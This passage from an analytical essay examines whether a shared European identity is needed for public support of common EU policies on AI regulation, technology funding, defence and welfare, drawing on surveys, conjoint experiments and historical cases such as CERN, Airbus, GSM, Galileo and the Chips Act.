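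None of these questions is about people in one country paying for something in another. The only one that mentions taxes is about buses and trains at home. The questions about buying technology come closer, but customers who pay a little more get a service in return, and in the Commission's survey people said that security (50%) and data protection (49%) would do most to make them switch. "EU-based" also includes providers in the customer's own country, so a Dane who moves her email from Google to a firm in Aarhus counts as willing to pay for European technology, as does a Pole who buys only Polish software. The Polish survey cannot distinguish national from European loyalty, because it combined domestic and European technologies in one question.

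People also do less for digital independence than they say they would. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, describes a consumer survey in which 62% said they would accept short-term disadvantages for the sake of digital independence. Only 6% of respondents used European AI applications, and 55% found switching too cumbersome.

Polish answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In March 2026, 89% of Poles told Cluster17 that Europe should rely less on other major powers, even at a higher cost. In the same month, only about half told YouGov that replacing American services was a good idea, and 38% had no opinion. The other major powers in Cluster17's question include Russia and China, and 95% of Poles see Russia as a competitor or a threat. By contrast, 58% regard the United States as a partner or close ally, compared with 35% across the six countries. Poles may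 therefore support self-reliance because they want independence from Russia, yet see no reason to give up American services such as Microsoft's.

The car rule suggests that common rules can run into these problems even when they need little common money. It is an EU rule about technology, similar in form to the AI Act, and 58% oppose it. Opponents outnumbered supporters in all six countries, with opposition ranging from 53% in Poland to 72% in Belgium, so people there could hardly blame a foreign public for imposing it. They seem to dislike the rule because it would change what they can buy. AI rules that made popular services worse or more expensive might meet the same reaction, and a stronger European identity would not obviously help.

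Willingness to pay for European technology varies a good deal between countries. In the Commission's digital survey, 76% of Danes and 73% of Swedes and Croats would switch to an EU-based provider at a higher price, but only 45% of Bulgarians and Czechs and 35% of Estonians would. Bulgarians and Czechs are also among the least likely to feel like EU citizens, which fits the identity-first view. Lower incomes could explain their reluctance equally well, since a slightly higher price matters more to people with less money. Experiments are needed to test whether feeling European causes support for common policy. Danes and Swedes don't fit the identity pattern neatly, because they are among the keenest on European technology, yet 57% in both countries oppose the single currency. They appear to judge each common project separately.

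Research is not among the public's top priorities for the EU budget. In the Commission's spring 2026 survey, respondents could choose several areas that the budget should go to first. Employment, social affairs and public health came first with 41%, followed by security and defence with 38%. Scientific research and innovation came seventh with 23%. Defence was the most popular choice in 13 countries, with 60% in Denmark and 56% in the Netherlands, while research led only in Italy, with 37%. These figures do not show that anyone would accept a larger budget for either purpose, because choosing among priorities is easier than agreeing to pay more. They do suggest that governments would find it easier to win voters' support for common spending on defence than on research, and that politicians therefore have a reason to describe chip plants and data centres as matters of security.

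### An experiment on national and international AI rules

In an ordinary poll, someone can support safe AI, fast innovation and national control all at once. A conjoint experiment makes people choose between packages. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each national sample had at least 2,000 people and matched the population by age, gender and education. Germany is the only EU member among the seven countries.

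Participants saw two proposals for regulating AI side by side. Each proposal had three features, and each feature took one of two forms:

- its aim was to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation;
- governments or technology firms would develop it;
- it would apply at the national or the international level.

That makes eight possible proposals. A computer paired them at random, never matching a proposal with itself. Each participant saw nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, they chose the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. Because the features were combined at random, the researchers can estimate how much each one influenced people's choices by comparing how often people chose proposals with it and with its alternative.

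Safety affected people's choices most. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, roughly 56% of the time against 44%. International proposals won only about 3 points more often than national ones. These gaps slightly understate people's preferences because the two proposals shown often shared a feature. Each proposal could be paired with seven others, three of which applied at the same level, so about 43% of pairs offered no choice between national and international rules. If we count only the pairs in which the levels differed, international proposals won about 53% of the time. The same calculation gives proposals that put safety first a win rate of about 60% against those that put innovation first.

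Participants slightly preferred international rules on AI over national ones. This preference was stronger for AI in warfare than in workplaces or policing, which makes sense because one country's rules on weapons are of little use if its enemies have none. People in Germany, Brazil, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national ones. Germans also favoured safety and government control. Lundgren and Tallberg say the EU's approach comes closest to what participants wanted overall, and argue that rules in line with public preferences are more likely to last.

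The experiment is weaker evidence about the EU than that conclusion might suggest. Germany alone cannot represent all 27 member states, especially as it is the largest and has more influence over European rules than any other. "International level" could also mean a UN treaty or an agreement among the rich democracies of the G7, so Germans who chose it did not necessarily want the AI Office in Brussels to decide. The proposals also did not say which countries would lose out. Respondents were not told, for example, that an international rule would close a factory in Stuttgart or that the German government had opposed it.

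Before the experiment, participants said how far they agreed that their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Those who agreed had a stronger preference for international AI rules. Left–right ideology made no difference to any of the three choices. This fits Hooghe and Marks's idea that attitudes to authority beyond the nation form a political division separate from the old argument about markets and the state.

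### Being outvoted

The question about sovereignty comes closest of any in these surveys to measuring whether people would accept being outvoted, but it does not measure this directly. Giving up a little sovereignty to solve a global problem sounds like a fair exchange, but people who are outvoted give it up and get a law they did not want.

Researchers could easily design a better test by taking an experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's, making the proposals EU laws, and telling participants whether their own government had voted for or against each one. If Germans liked a law almost as much after learning that Germany had lost the vote on it, that would be something like losers' consent. If support collapsed, they would be reacting like the Danes in Weiler's example. To test support for common spending, researchers could vary where the plant is located and how much each country pays.

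Trust in the EU is sometimes used as a substitute measure of shared identity. In the Commission's spring 2026 survey, 51% of people said they trusted the EU and 37% said they trusted their national government. But the identity-first argument is about trust between peoples, and trusting the EU is different from trusting the Greeks or the Germans.

The gap between those two figures raises a difficulty for the argument, though. A government that loses a Council vote may not have had its own public's support. Suppose that a national government opposed a strict AI safety law because its start-ups complained, and was outvoted. If its citizens' views match those of Europeans overall, 80% of whom want careful regulation, the ministers and the start-ups would have lost, but most citizens would have no defeat to accept. Those who trusted Brussels more than their own ministers might be pleased.

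Conversely, a government can vote for a law that most of its citizens dislike, as the polls on petrol cars suggest. The Council vote then doesn't show that the law passed against the wishes of most people in that country.

### Similar opinions and a shared identity

Some people see the similarity of all these answers as evidence that a European people already exists. The French journal *Le Grand Continent* published the boldest version of this argument in December 2026. Cluster17 questioned 6,141 people in all 27 member states for the journal's Eurobazooka survey. Puel (2026), in *L'opinion publique européenne existe* ("European public opinion exists"), presents the results as proof that Europeans already think on a continental scale about Trump, Putin and technological dependence. Of those surveyed, 56% saw the American president as an enemy of Europe and 6% as a friend, 42% thought the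 EU was a "vassal" of the United States, and 58% thought Russia was at war with Europe.

The survey's 6,141 respondents average about 227 per country, so a national figure could easily be wrong by six or seven points. The survey is therefore better at describing Europeans as a whole than at showing that two countries agree. Still, some differences between countries are far too large to be sampling error. When asked whether they would join the army or encourage a relative to do so, 45% of Europeans said yes and 46% said no, but 75% said yes in Sweden and 35% in Italy.

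Even perfect agreement on technology policy would not make Europeans one people. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Germans, Brazilians, South Africans, Indians and Britons all prefer safe AI to fast innovation and international rules to national ones, yet nobody concludes from this that they share an identity. People with similar worries who read similar news will often reach similar conclusions separately. People can also share an identity while disagreeing bitterly about policy, as the French do over pensions.

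Defenders of the Eurobazooka claim could fairly reply that it is about public opinion, not kinship. Grimm complained in the 1990s that Europe lacked a common public debate, and people who worry about the same dangers at the same time at least have something to debate. But Europeans could all dislike Donald Trump just from watching their own countries' television. To show that a common debate exists, researchers would need evidence that Europeans hear one another's arguments, which opinion polls don't measure.

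Questions about obligations are more informative. In its March poll, Cluster17 asked people in the six countries whether they would support sending their country's forces to defend another EU member under attack, and 81% said yes. For a member of NATO, the military alliance that includes the United States and Turkey, the figure was 76%. The five-point gap was wider in Italy (73% for an EU member, 63% for a NATO member) and absent in Belgium (86% for both), while Germans were slightly more willing to defend a NATO member (84%, against 83% for an EU member). Many countries belong to both, so people may have had Poland or Estonia in mind each time. Still, these answers look more like loyalty to allies in general than a special bond between Europeans.

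In the same poll, 76% agreed that there is "a shared European way of life that is worth defending", ranging from 63% in France to 84% in Germany. This is the closest any of these polls comes to the cultural identity hoped for in the ECFR essay. But a French socialist and a Polish nationalist could both agree with the phrase and mean opposite things by it, and Kundnani would want to know whether they include their Muslim neighbours in that way of life.

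Similar opinions on technology policy may be useful even without a shared identity, because Finns and Portuguese who want the same AI law are close to Majone's case of a rule without losers. But almost every technology question in these surveys asks about something all Europeans could have at once, rather than something only one country can have, such as a particular chip plant.

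## Whether feeling European causes support for common institutions

Few researchers dispute that people who feel European are more likely to support the EU. The identity-first argument depends on the stronger claim that feeling European causes this support. If it does, making Finns feel more European would also make them more willing to help pay for a chip plant in Saxony. If the two merely occur in the same people, governments could spend decades promoting European identity through flags and student exchanges without getting any closer to a common fund.

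In *What drives pro-EU preferences?*, Mauerer, Pili and Puy (2026) compared European identity with opinions of EU membership, using a 2017 survey of 14 member states with over 85% of the EU's population. They kept the roughly 10,000 respondents who called their country's membership either good or bad. Respondents had rated from 1 to 11 how strongly they identified with their region, their country and Europe. In 11 of the 14 countries, the gap between the national and European ratings predicted opinions of membership better than views on immigration or income differences did. Across all the countries, a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with about half the odds of calling membership good, which is the difference between a 75% chance and a 60% chance. The link was strongest in Poland and France and absent in Bulgaria.

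This fits Hooghe and Marks's idea that it matters how people rank their identities. But interviewers questioned each person only once, so approving of membership could instead lead people to feel European. A Pole who thinks EU money improved her town may come to like the EU and eventually feel European. In 10 of the 14 countries, people who saw a benefit from EU funds in their daily lives were more likely to approve of membership. People who were satisfied with their region's economy were more likely to approve in all 14. Someone who thinks joining was a mistake also has an obvious reason to give Europe a low rating when the next question is about identity.

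A third factor may also cause people both to feel European and to support common institutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of graduates and 20% of other people support a chip fund, and that feeling European makes no difference. In a town of 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates, 80 of the graduates and 40 of the others feel European. A pollster would find that 47% of those who feel European support the fund (56 of 120), against 30% of the rest (24 of 80). The 17-point gap comes entirely from education. Researchers can remove it by comparing graduates with graduates, but they can do this only for factors they have measured, and general trust in other people or a generous temperament is much harder to measure than education.

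### What an experiment has to vary

Experiments deal with this problem by assigning something at random, and they can show the effect of only what they assign. Most experiments about Europe randomize the policy. A conjoint experiment can establish that fewer people choose a fund when it moves money between countries. It can also compare how people with strong and weak European identities react, but that comparison is still a correlation, because identity was not randomized and may be related to respondents' schooling, income and opinion of their own government.

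A framing experiment comes closer, because researchers vary how they describe Europe before they ask about a policy. Ignácz and Ciornei, in *Does European identity shape supranational solidarity?*, ran one in Spain in 2023 and in Germany in 2024. They tested the claim, which they attribute to David Miller and the American political theorist Michael Walzer, that political identities make people willing to share risks and resources. They described the EU as an economic, a political or a cultural community. People who saw the EU as a cultural union were more supportive of EU unemployment benefits. The descriptions made less difference to support for member states in financial trouble.

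The result on unemployment benefits is about the best experimental evidence for Miller's side, and it is awkward for Habermas, who hoped that shared political principles would be enough. The evidence is still modest, because a few sentences in a questionnaire change what someone has in mind for several minutes. A lifelong attachment may work differently, and researchers cannot assign one at random. The experiment also varied what kind of community Europe was said to be, but did not test the effect of how strongly people belong to it. The weaker result on crisis aid may mean that people already had firm views about bailouts, which a new description could not easily change.

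### Paying for people abroad

In January 2012, Germany was contributing the largest share of the rescue funds for countries such as Greece and Portugal. That month, Bechtel, Hainmueller and Margalit surveyed 5,000 German voters online and another 1,000 by telephone for *Preferences for International Redistribution* (2014). In the online survey, 61% opposed the payments and 28% favoured them, and fewer than 5% wanted Germany to pay in more.

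The researchers first tested whether financial self-interest explained people's views on the bailouts. Income, employment and having a job that depended on European trade explained little. Altruism and cosmopolitanism explained more. To measure altruism, the researchers told respondents that they might win a €100 voucher and asked how much of it they would give to charity. Those who pledged more than half were 12 percentage points less likely to oppose the bailouts than those who pledged nothing. The researchers measured cosmopolitanism by asking whether people found national and international events more interesting than local ones. The most cosmopolitan Germans were about 30 percentage points less likely to oppose the bailouts than the least cosmopolitan. In the sample as a whole, 57% were opposed.

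These links held after Bechtel and colleagues controlled for education, income and knowledge of the bailouts, though they warn that such data cannot prove causation. The cosmopolitanism question also has little to do with Europe, since a German who follows Japanese politics closely would score highly without feeling European. The link also shrank when answers had consequences. On a five-point scale, the most and least cosmopolitan respondents differed by 0.47 when they only said whether Germany should pay more or less, but by 0.34 among those who agreed to have their position sent to members of parliament under their own name.

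The researchers randomly varied only the size of Germany's contribution to a bailout, asking people how they would vote if it were €123 billion, €189 billion, €211 billion or €418 billion. Compared with €123 billion, opposition was 3 points higher at €189 billion, 6 points higher at €211 billion and 16 points higher at €418 billion. Rich and poor households reacted in much the same way, so people seem to have been thinking more about the cost to Germany than the cost to themselves. The experiment shows that cost affects support for a bailout, but it does not test whether feeling European does.

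Bailouts go to governments, but Kuhn and Kamm (2019), in *The national boundaries of solidarity*, studied support for helping individuals. In 2015 they asked 1,850 people in the Netherlands and 1,920 in Spain whether they would personally make some sacrifice, "for example paying a little more income taxes", to help the unemployed. They asked a randomly chosen third of respondents about the unemployed in their own country, a third about those in Germany and a third about those in Greece.

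The odds that respondents would agree to help an unemployed person were about 80% lower in the Netherlands and 72% lower in Spain when that person was foreign. If half of a Dutch group agreed to help the Dutch unemployed, only about 17% of a similar group would agree to help foreigners. Respondents treated Germans and Greeks alike, although Greece was in a deep depression and Germany was doing very well. They were apparently reacting to whether the person was a compatriot and paying little attention to need. Controlling for respondents' income and employment status hardly changed the result, which makes it less likely that people favoured compatriots because they expected to need the benefits themselves.

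Kuhn and Kamm also asked how attached people felt to Europe, from "not at all" to "very". Their estimates make it possible to work out how much higher the odds of a yes were among the most attached than among the least attached:

| Who would get the help | Netherlands | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people at home | 3.1 times higher | 2.3 times higher |
| Unemployed people in Germany or Greece | 9.5 times higher | 2.9 times higher |

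The row about people at home matters most for the question of cause. The people most attached to Europe were also much more willing to help unemployed compatriots, and attachment to Europe is an unlikely reason for that. They are probably more generous or more trusting in general, or better able to afford it. In Spain, these differences could account for almost the whole pattern, since the extra willingness to help foreigners was too small to distinguish from chance. In the Netherlands, a good deal of the pattern seems to be specific to helping foreigners. Even there, the most attached people's odds of helping a German or a Greek were only about a third of their odds of helping a compatriot.

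A laboratory experiment gave a more hopeful result. Kuhn, Solaz and van Elsas (2015) studied how people in Britain and Germany shared real money across borders. According to Kuhn and Kamm, participants who identified as European were as generous to anonymous people in other member states as to people at home, while the others favoured their compatriots. This is better evidence than survey answers because the money was real, but sharing money once does not commit anyone to paying a tax every year. The participants who felt European may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

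None of this shows that Europeans have a special bond with one another. A Dutch engineer who would help a Greek might be just as willing to help a Canadian, in which case European identity would not be the reason. According to *Bounded solidarity?*, a report on an experiment with about 8,900 people in eight countries, most research on European solidarity during the pandemic could not distinguish a European bond from a general willingness to help foreigners, because it had no comparison with countries outside the EU. Kuhn and Kamm's study also lacks this comparison.

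Support also depends on a scheme's design. Nicoli, Kuhn and Burgoon (2020), in *Collective Identities, European Solidarity*, used a conjoint experiment in 13 member states in autumn 2018 to study support for European social insurance. Compared with people with stronger European identities, those attached mainly to their region or nation were less supportive of generous schemes and of schemes that redistributed more between countries. They also preferred national governments to run the schemes. A weak European identity thus seems to go with resistance to particular features, which negotiators could scale back. The experiment randomized policy features but not identities, so these differences have the same possible explanations as the ones in Spain and the Netherlands.

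The pattern also holds for spending outside a crisis. JCMS Blog's *In God we trust?* describes 17,147 interviews in 15 member states about cohesion policy, the EU's spending on poorer regions. The kind of European identity people held predicted whether they wanted their country to contribute more, less or about the same.

### When circumstances change

If identity were the main cause of support, support should change about as slowly as identity does. *Social Europe during polycrises*, by Butorac and Ciornei, can test this better than most studies because it uses four waves of a panel survey from 2020 to 2025 in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The survey asked whether the EU should take over powers in social policy from national governments. Identity was the strongest and most stable predictor of support. People with an exclusively national identity opposed the transfer whether or not there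 was a crisis. Economic hardship reduced support only during crises, and trust in the EU raised it.

But support also rose and fell over those five years, and was highest after crises. Identities seldom change that fast, so identity may explain quite well who supports or opposes a stronger EU, but very little of why overall support rises. Butorac and Ciornei attribute the gains to whether people could see the EU acting and thought it acted fairly. This is close to Scharpf's output legitimacy, and governments can act on it in the next five years, whereas a change in identity could take a generation.

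The type of crisis also seems to matter. Kyriazi, Pellegata and Ronchi (2023) found that identity and self-interest both explained less of people's attitudes to European solidarity during the pandemic than they usually do. They think this is because the virus was a common outside threat that appeared, at least at first, to hit every country alike, whereas the euro crisis had set creditors against debtors. Even in the euro crisis, identity did not always explain why people disagreed. *Financial Bailouts*, a summary of research by Hainmueller and others, describes surveys in four large European economies in which neither self-interest nor support for the EU explained the disagreement. Instead, voters on the left and right expected different things to happen if governments left the crisis to the market.

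Technology policy involves both kinds of situation. Losing access to American cloud services would stop work in offices in Lisbon and Tallinn at the same time, much as the pandemic did. Deciding which country gets a new chip plant is closer to the euro crisis, because countries' interests conflict.

### An army that can outvote its members

Political scientists call taxing, borrowing, defence and policing core state powers because they are the most closely tied to being a state. *Collective Identities, European Solidarity* notes that many people think sharing these powers requires some collective identity, especially when it involves transferring money. Defence should therefore be a hard case for the view that the EU can do without a shared identity.

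In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Nicoli, Burgoon and Van Der Duin (2025), in *Citizen Support for a European Defense Union*, put the matter to 750 people in each of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Each person saw three pairs of defence plans, chose one from each pair and rated all six. The plans varied at random in six ways:

- whether the money would improve national armies or build a European one;
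- who would pay;
- whether one country could block a decision;
- whether countries could opt out;
- whether they would buy equipment together;
- whether the force would have 5,000 or 50,000 troops.

People favoured 37% of the plans, opposed 22% and were neutral about the rest. Only 4.3% of them rejected five or all six of the plans they saw. They generally preferred the more ambitious plans. A plan that changed the least would win about 35% of the time against a random alternative, while one that expanded the EU's powers the most would win 55%.

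The answers on voting bear on losers' consent. Respondents in all five countries preferred majority decisions to giving each country a veto. They also leaned against letting countries opt out, although the Dutch leaned slightly the other way, and the overall preference became too weak to be sure of when Nicoli and colleagues took account of the rival plan in each pair. So people tended to choose an arrangement under which their own country might have to send soldiers after losing a vote, though they may not have thought of it that way. A French respondent who reads "no country can block a decision" may well picture Hungary losing the vote, and the experiment never told anyone that their own government had lost.

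Respondents were more cautious about funding. Their most popular source was existing national military spending, and they preferred a 1% tax rise for the rich to a 0.5% rise for everyone. The experiment did not test how people would feel about paying for soldiers from a particular other country.

The researchers acknowledge several reasons for caution. The description of joint purchasing may have sounded better than the alternative, and the introduction presented negotiations on a defence pact as already under way, so people who disliked the whole idea could not easily say so. The survey covered no country in central, eastern or northern Europe, and respondents were not hearing a campaign from opponents at the time. The experiment also did not vary identity. Its results are good evidence that a common army can attract support without a single European people, but they can't show whether it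 would still do so without the milder feeling of being both French and European.

### The studies closest to technology

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that changes how European people feel and then asks them about AI law or chip plants. The nearest evidence on regulation is *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026), which analysed an April 2025 online survey of 1,269 adults. Respondents rated their support for regulating AI to prevent social, economic and ethical risks from 0 to 10. The average was 6.9, and almost a third chose 10.

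People who thought the EU's values were very similar to their own scored about 1.5 points higher than people who thought them very different, with other factors held equal. Full trust in the European Parliament was associated with a score about one point higher than no trust. Trust in Spain's lower house, satisfaction with the Spanish government and similarity to that government's values had no clear link with scores. Miranda Olivares and colleagues conclude that the legitimacy of AI regulation in Spain depends more on the European level than on the national one.

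That may be right, but the question left out who would do the regulating. A Spaniard who wants strict rules for technology companies has good reason to like the EU, which is known for writing them, so the preference for rules could lead to approval of the EU rather than the reverse. Sharing the EU's values is also not the same as feeling European. The measures overlap too, and the researchers had to drop trust in the European Commission from their analysis because it was so hard to separate from trust in the Parliament.

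The strongest predictor was a preference for state intervention over free markets. Support for regulation was about 1.6 points higher at the interventionist end of that scale than at the free-market end. People who wanted experts to decide instead of the government also supported regulation more, which fits Majone's case for leaving regulation to experts. A Spaniard can hold either preference without any view on who counts as European.

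In *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, Rozas and Pérez-Durán used a conjoint experiment to test what makes people trust a regulator. They showed 1,200 Spaniards profiles of an imaginary EU agency for AI. For both the management board and the ethics committee, the profiles varied in how the member states were represented, which interest groups took part and whether decisions were binding. This design can separate two sources of trust that the survey combines. If trust depended heavily on how the member states were represented, that would support the pluralists. If the interest groups mattered more, a regulator could earn trust through its composition, whatever people felt about Europe.

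In *Rally Around the Regulatory Polity?*, Bien and Heermann examine the effect of an outside threat through experiments carried out in Germany, France, Poland, Spain and Sweden in December 2025 and January 2026. In one, they inform people about the Trump administration's demands that the EU abandon its digital regulation and test whether people rally to the rules or would rather trade them away in tariff negotiations. In another, they remind people of Europe's dependence on China or the United States and then ask them to choose between packages of digital policy. They expect a sense of threat to increase support for policies that favour European control, and fear of retaliation to reduce it.

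Their experiments are directly relevant to the hope in the ECFR essay that Trump and Putin will supply the "them" that Europe needs. But they vary the threat, and a threat can raise support for common institutions without changing anybody's identity. People may defend a law because they dislike being bullied, or because they now realise that they rely on Microsoft. To show that threats work through identity, researchers would have to measure how strongly people feel European after reading about the threat, and even then they would need to rule out that the threat raised that feeling and support separately.

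### Rules, spending and core state powers

There is little sign that people need to feel European to support common rules. The Spanish correlations are compatible with some effect of identity, but views about markets and experts predict support for AI regulation at least as well. The welfare studies are barely relevant here, because they test whether people will give money to foreigners, which an AI law doesn't require. The preference for majority decisions in the defence experiment could carry over to technology. It would be somewhat surprising if people accepted majority votes on sending soldiers but not on labelling chatbots, though this could happen if the law affected their daily lives and the army did not. Police use of facial recognition is the obvious doubtful case, since it involves a core state power as well as a technology.

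The evidence that European identity matters is strongest for common spending, but experiments on spending also show most clearly that other things matter. People are much less willing to pay when the money goes abroad, and they become less willing as the cost rises. In some countries, feeling attached to Europe seems to reduce the reluctance to send money abroad, although part of that effect is probably due to attached people being more generous in general. A reasonable guess is that a stronger European identity would make it somewhat easier to win support for a common fund, but this evidence doesn't show that a fund would fail without it.

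It is hard to say how large the penalty would be for technology. A Dutch taxpayer who helps an unemployed Greek gets nothing back, whereas a Finn who helps pay for the plant in Saxony may get chips, which should make the fund easier to accept. But the first recipient of the money would be a profitable company, and people may feel less for its shareholders than for someone who has lost a job. If the fund gave each country a fixed share of the output, it would be closer to a purchase than to redistribution. The resistance that Nicoli, Kuhn and Burgoon found grew with redistribution, so under such a fund it might largely disappear. A European programme to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI would effectively be welfare, so Kuhn and Kamm's results should apply to it almost unchanged.

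The defence experiment weakens the claim that people will share core state powers only within a single nation, at least when they feel threatened from outside. Its findings apply best to joint purchases of technology that people already regard as part of defence, such as secure communications or military AI. A general subsidy for data centres would also have to be justified as defence, and voters might not believe that. The experiment is weaker evidence that people would accept common taxes, because participants liked a common army better when the rich or the existing military budget paid for it. Costa's proposed levy on large digital companies has the same attraction, because most voters will expect somebody else to bear it, and many of those companies are American. Its popularity would therefore be little evidence that Europeans are ready to be taxed for one another.

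## What joint European technology rules and projects show

Polls and experiments record what people tell researchers. The results of more than seventy years of joint European technology rules and projects offer a rough test of the rival explanations. If the lack of a shared identity is the main obstacle, projects should fail where voters resent sharing with foreigners. If the main obstacle is vetoes, lack of money or rivalry between national industries, projects should fail even where voters approve.

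The table covers only nine well-known cases, so it favours projects that went ahead. Nobody keeps a record of the joint laboratories that ministers quietly dropped because they expected trouble at home, and identity would have mattered most in those cases. Most of the projects also lack polling. For example, nobody seems to have asked Danes in 1953 how they felt about paying for a laboratory in Geneva. The cases are evidence against the strong claim that countries cannot build expensive things together until they feel like one people, but they are much weaker evidence that identity makes no difference.

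| Case | Decision rule | Who paid | Who gained most | Public attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, 1954 | Treaty, then two-thirds votes on the budget | Member states, roughly by income | Physicists, the Geneva area | Low | World's leading particle physics laboratory |
| Airbus, from 1969 | Agreement among the governments taking part | Those governments and the manufacturers | Aircraft workers in the same countries | High when jobs were at risk | First overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2003 |
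| GSM phone standard, 1987 | Consensus among telecoms authorities | Network operators and their customers | Phone users, Nokia, Ericsson | Almost none | Adopted around the world |
| Galileo satellites, 2007 | Qualified majority | EU budget | Space companies, users of navigation | Low | Works, but started eight years late |
| GDPR (data protection), 2016 | Qualified majority | Companies that hold data | People whose data they hold | High | In force; the Commission wants to loosen it |
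| Gaia-X (cloud), 2020 | Votes in an association of members | Members, with some national grants | Mostly cloud specialists | Low | Standards and labels, but no European cloud |
| Covid recovery borrowing, 2020 | Unanimity and 27 national approvals | Future EU budgets | Italy, Spain and poorer members | Very high | Governments borrowed and spent on a scale new to the EU |
| Chips Act, 2023 | Qualified majority for the law; each state decides its own subsidies | Mainly the host states | Chip makers and host regions | High near the sites | Some plants, far below target |
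| AI Act, 2024 | Qualified majority | Companies that build or use AI | People whom AI systems assess | Moderate | In force in stages, with pressure to delay |

### A laboratory and an airliner

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is evidence against the view that European countries need a common identity before they can cooperate. Twelve countries founded it nine years after the Second World War, including West Germany and seven countries that Germany had occupied. Each member has one vote, and the members adopt the budget by a two-thirds majority, so they can outvote a government on money, whereas the EU's long-term budget needs the agreement of every member government.

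Hoos and Irgens, who lead Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute CERN's success largely to its design. A treaty gives it stable funding, no company or single government controls it, and its people and machines are in one place. Each country sends a scientist and a political delegate to the governing body. They also say the founders trusted scientists, which is probably easier than trusting whole foreign peoples.

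Few taxpayers took notice of CERN. Geneva's voters approved the laboratory in June 1953 by about 16,500 votes to 7,300, but they were deciding only whether to host it. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969 because of the cost, though Spain rejoined in 1983. Particle physics is also unusually easy to share, because a Swede loses nothing when an Italian reads the same paper about the Higgs boson.

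Aircraft are harder to share, since every country wants the factories. The British government helped plan the first Airbus but pulled out in 1969 because it doubted the plane would sell. France and West Germany went ahead without it, and a British state company joined ten years later. The partners divided the work roughly in proportion to their funding, so most of what French taxpayers spent supported French jobs. This arrangement requires very little generosity towards foreigners, but it is inefficient because the parts of each plane have to travel between countries.

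In 2006, wiring made in Hamburg for the A380, Airbus's largest plane, did not fit when it reached Toulouse, partly because engineers at the two sites used different versions of the design software. Deliveries slipped by about two years. When the company announced 10,000 job losses in 2007, French unions complained that Germany was bearing too few of the cuts. The identity-first argument predicts this kind of national resentment, and voters cared about the jobs at stake. Airbus survived the dispute, partly because the partners could not easily have separated by then. Like CERN, it was founded by a few countries that chose to take part, and a country that disliked the terms could stay out without blocking the rest.

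### Phones and "hidden integration"

In February 1987 telecoms officials from 15 countries met in Madeira to choose the radio technology for a common mobile phone network. Thirteen countries preferred one design, while France and West Germany preferred another that their own manufacturers had worked on. The decision required consensus, so those two could block it. Ministers settled the dispute in May, largely in the majority's favour, and in September operators from 13 countries promised to open compatible networks. The obstacle was industrial rivalry, and a small number of people removed it by bargaining, without most customers knowing there had been a dispute.

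The historians Thomas Misa and Johan Schot call this sort of process "hidden integration". In *Inventing Europe* (2005) they argue that engineers, companies and international committees linked European countries through railways, power grids and broadcasting, often outside the institutions that became the EU. Histories about treaties and statesmen tend to leave this out. People fought over the networks, which could also cut places off from one another, so Misa and Schot do not treat the process as harmonious or inevitable.

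Hidden integration is good evidence that extensive technical cooperation is possible without a shared identity. It fits Moravcsik's view that the EU works best on matters voters ignore. It gives less support to the view that common institutions produce a shared identity, because a Portuguese student whose phone works in Helsinki has no particular reason to think about Finns. Hidden integration also depends on costs being small or included in prices. Phone operators could recover the cost of new equipment through customers' bills, but a government cannot hide a new tax that way.

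### Governments that lost the vote

Galileo began as a partnership with private companies, which failed to agree among themselves. In 2007 the Commission proposed to pay for the satellites with €3.4 billion of public money, much of it left over from the farm budget. Germany wanted to pay through the European Space Agency, which awards contracts to countries in proportion to their contributions, but it was outvoted on the EU's financing plan in November 2007. Spain opposed a further decision days later because it wanted a ground centre.

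Both countries stayed in Galileo and paid, a rare example of losers' consent over common technology spending. The example is modest because most Germans probably never heard about the vote, and a company in Bremen won the contract for the first 14 operational satellites in 2010. The system opened for use in December 2016 instead of 2008. The failure of the private partnership caused much of the delay, and technical trouble and contract disputes added to it.

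The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information that organisations hold about them. Austria voted against it in 2016 because it thought parts of the text were weaker than Austrian law. It still applied the regulation, and the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems became one of its best-known users. Regulators can also be outvoted on enforcement. In 2023 Ireland's regulator did not want to fine Meta, the owner of Facebook, for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The other countries' regulators overruled it, and it imposed a fine of €1.2 billion. The decision caused no unrest in Dublin, though the fine fell on an American company and the money goes to the Irish treasury.

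The AI Act provides little evidence about losers' consent because all 27 governments endorsed it in February 2024. Three months earlier, France, Germany and Italy, which had AI companies to protect, had tried to replace binding rules for the largest models with codes of conduct. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for systems such as hiring software from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. In early 2026 the Council and the Parliament both backed a delay. The arguments were about unfinished technical standards, the cost to companies and competition with the United States, and hardly anyone objected to living under rules that other Europeans had helped to write.

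The same Commission package would loosen parts of the GDPR. So far, opposition to the common rules has come mainly from the companies that bear their costs. An EU security label for cloud services stalled for years in disputes over industrial and trade policy. France wanted the strictest level to exclude suppliers subject to foreign law, while governments such as the Dutch and Irish did not.

### The real chip plant in Saxony

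The Taiwanese company TSMC and three European firms are building a chip plant in Dresden that will cost more than €10 billion. TSMC owns 70% of it, and the European firms own the rest. The German government is paying €5 billion, while Finland is paying nothing directly.

The Chips Act of 2023 made national subsidies the usual way to support big chip factories. Its headline figure was €43 billion, but only €3.3 billion of that was to come from the EU budget. For big factories, the Act mainly made it easier for the Commission to approve national subsidies. The host country's taxpayers pay and the host region gets the jobs, so Finnish voters are not asked to subsidise a factory in Saxony. In return for favourable treatment, these factories must give priority to certain orders if the Council declares a chip crisis by qualified majority. Finland therefore has some legal protection in a shortage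 without having contributed to the subsidy.

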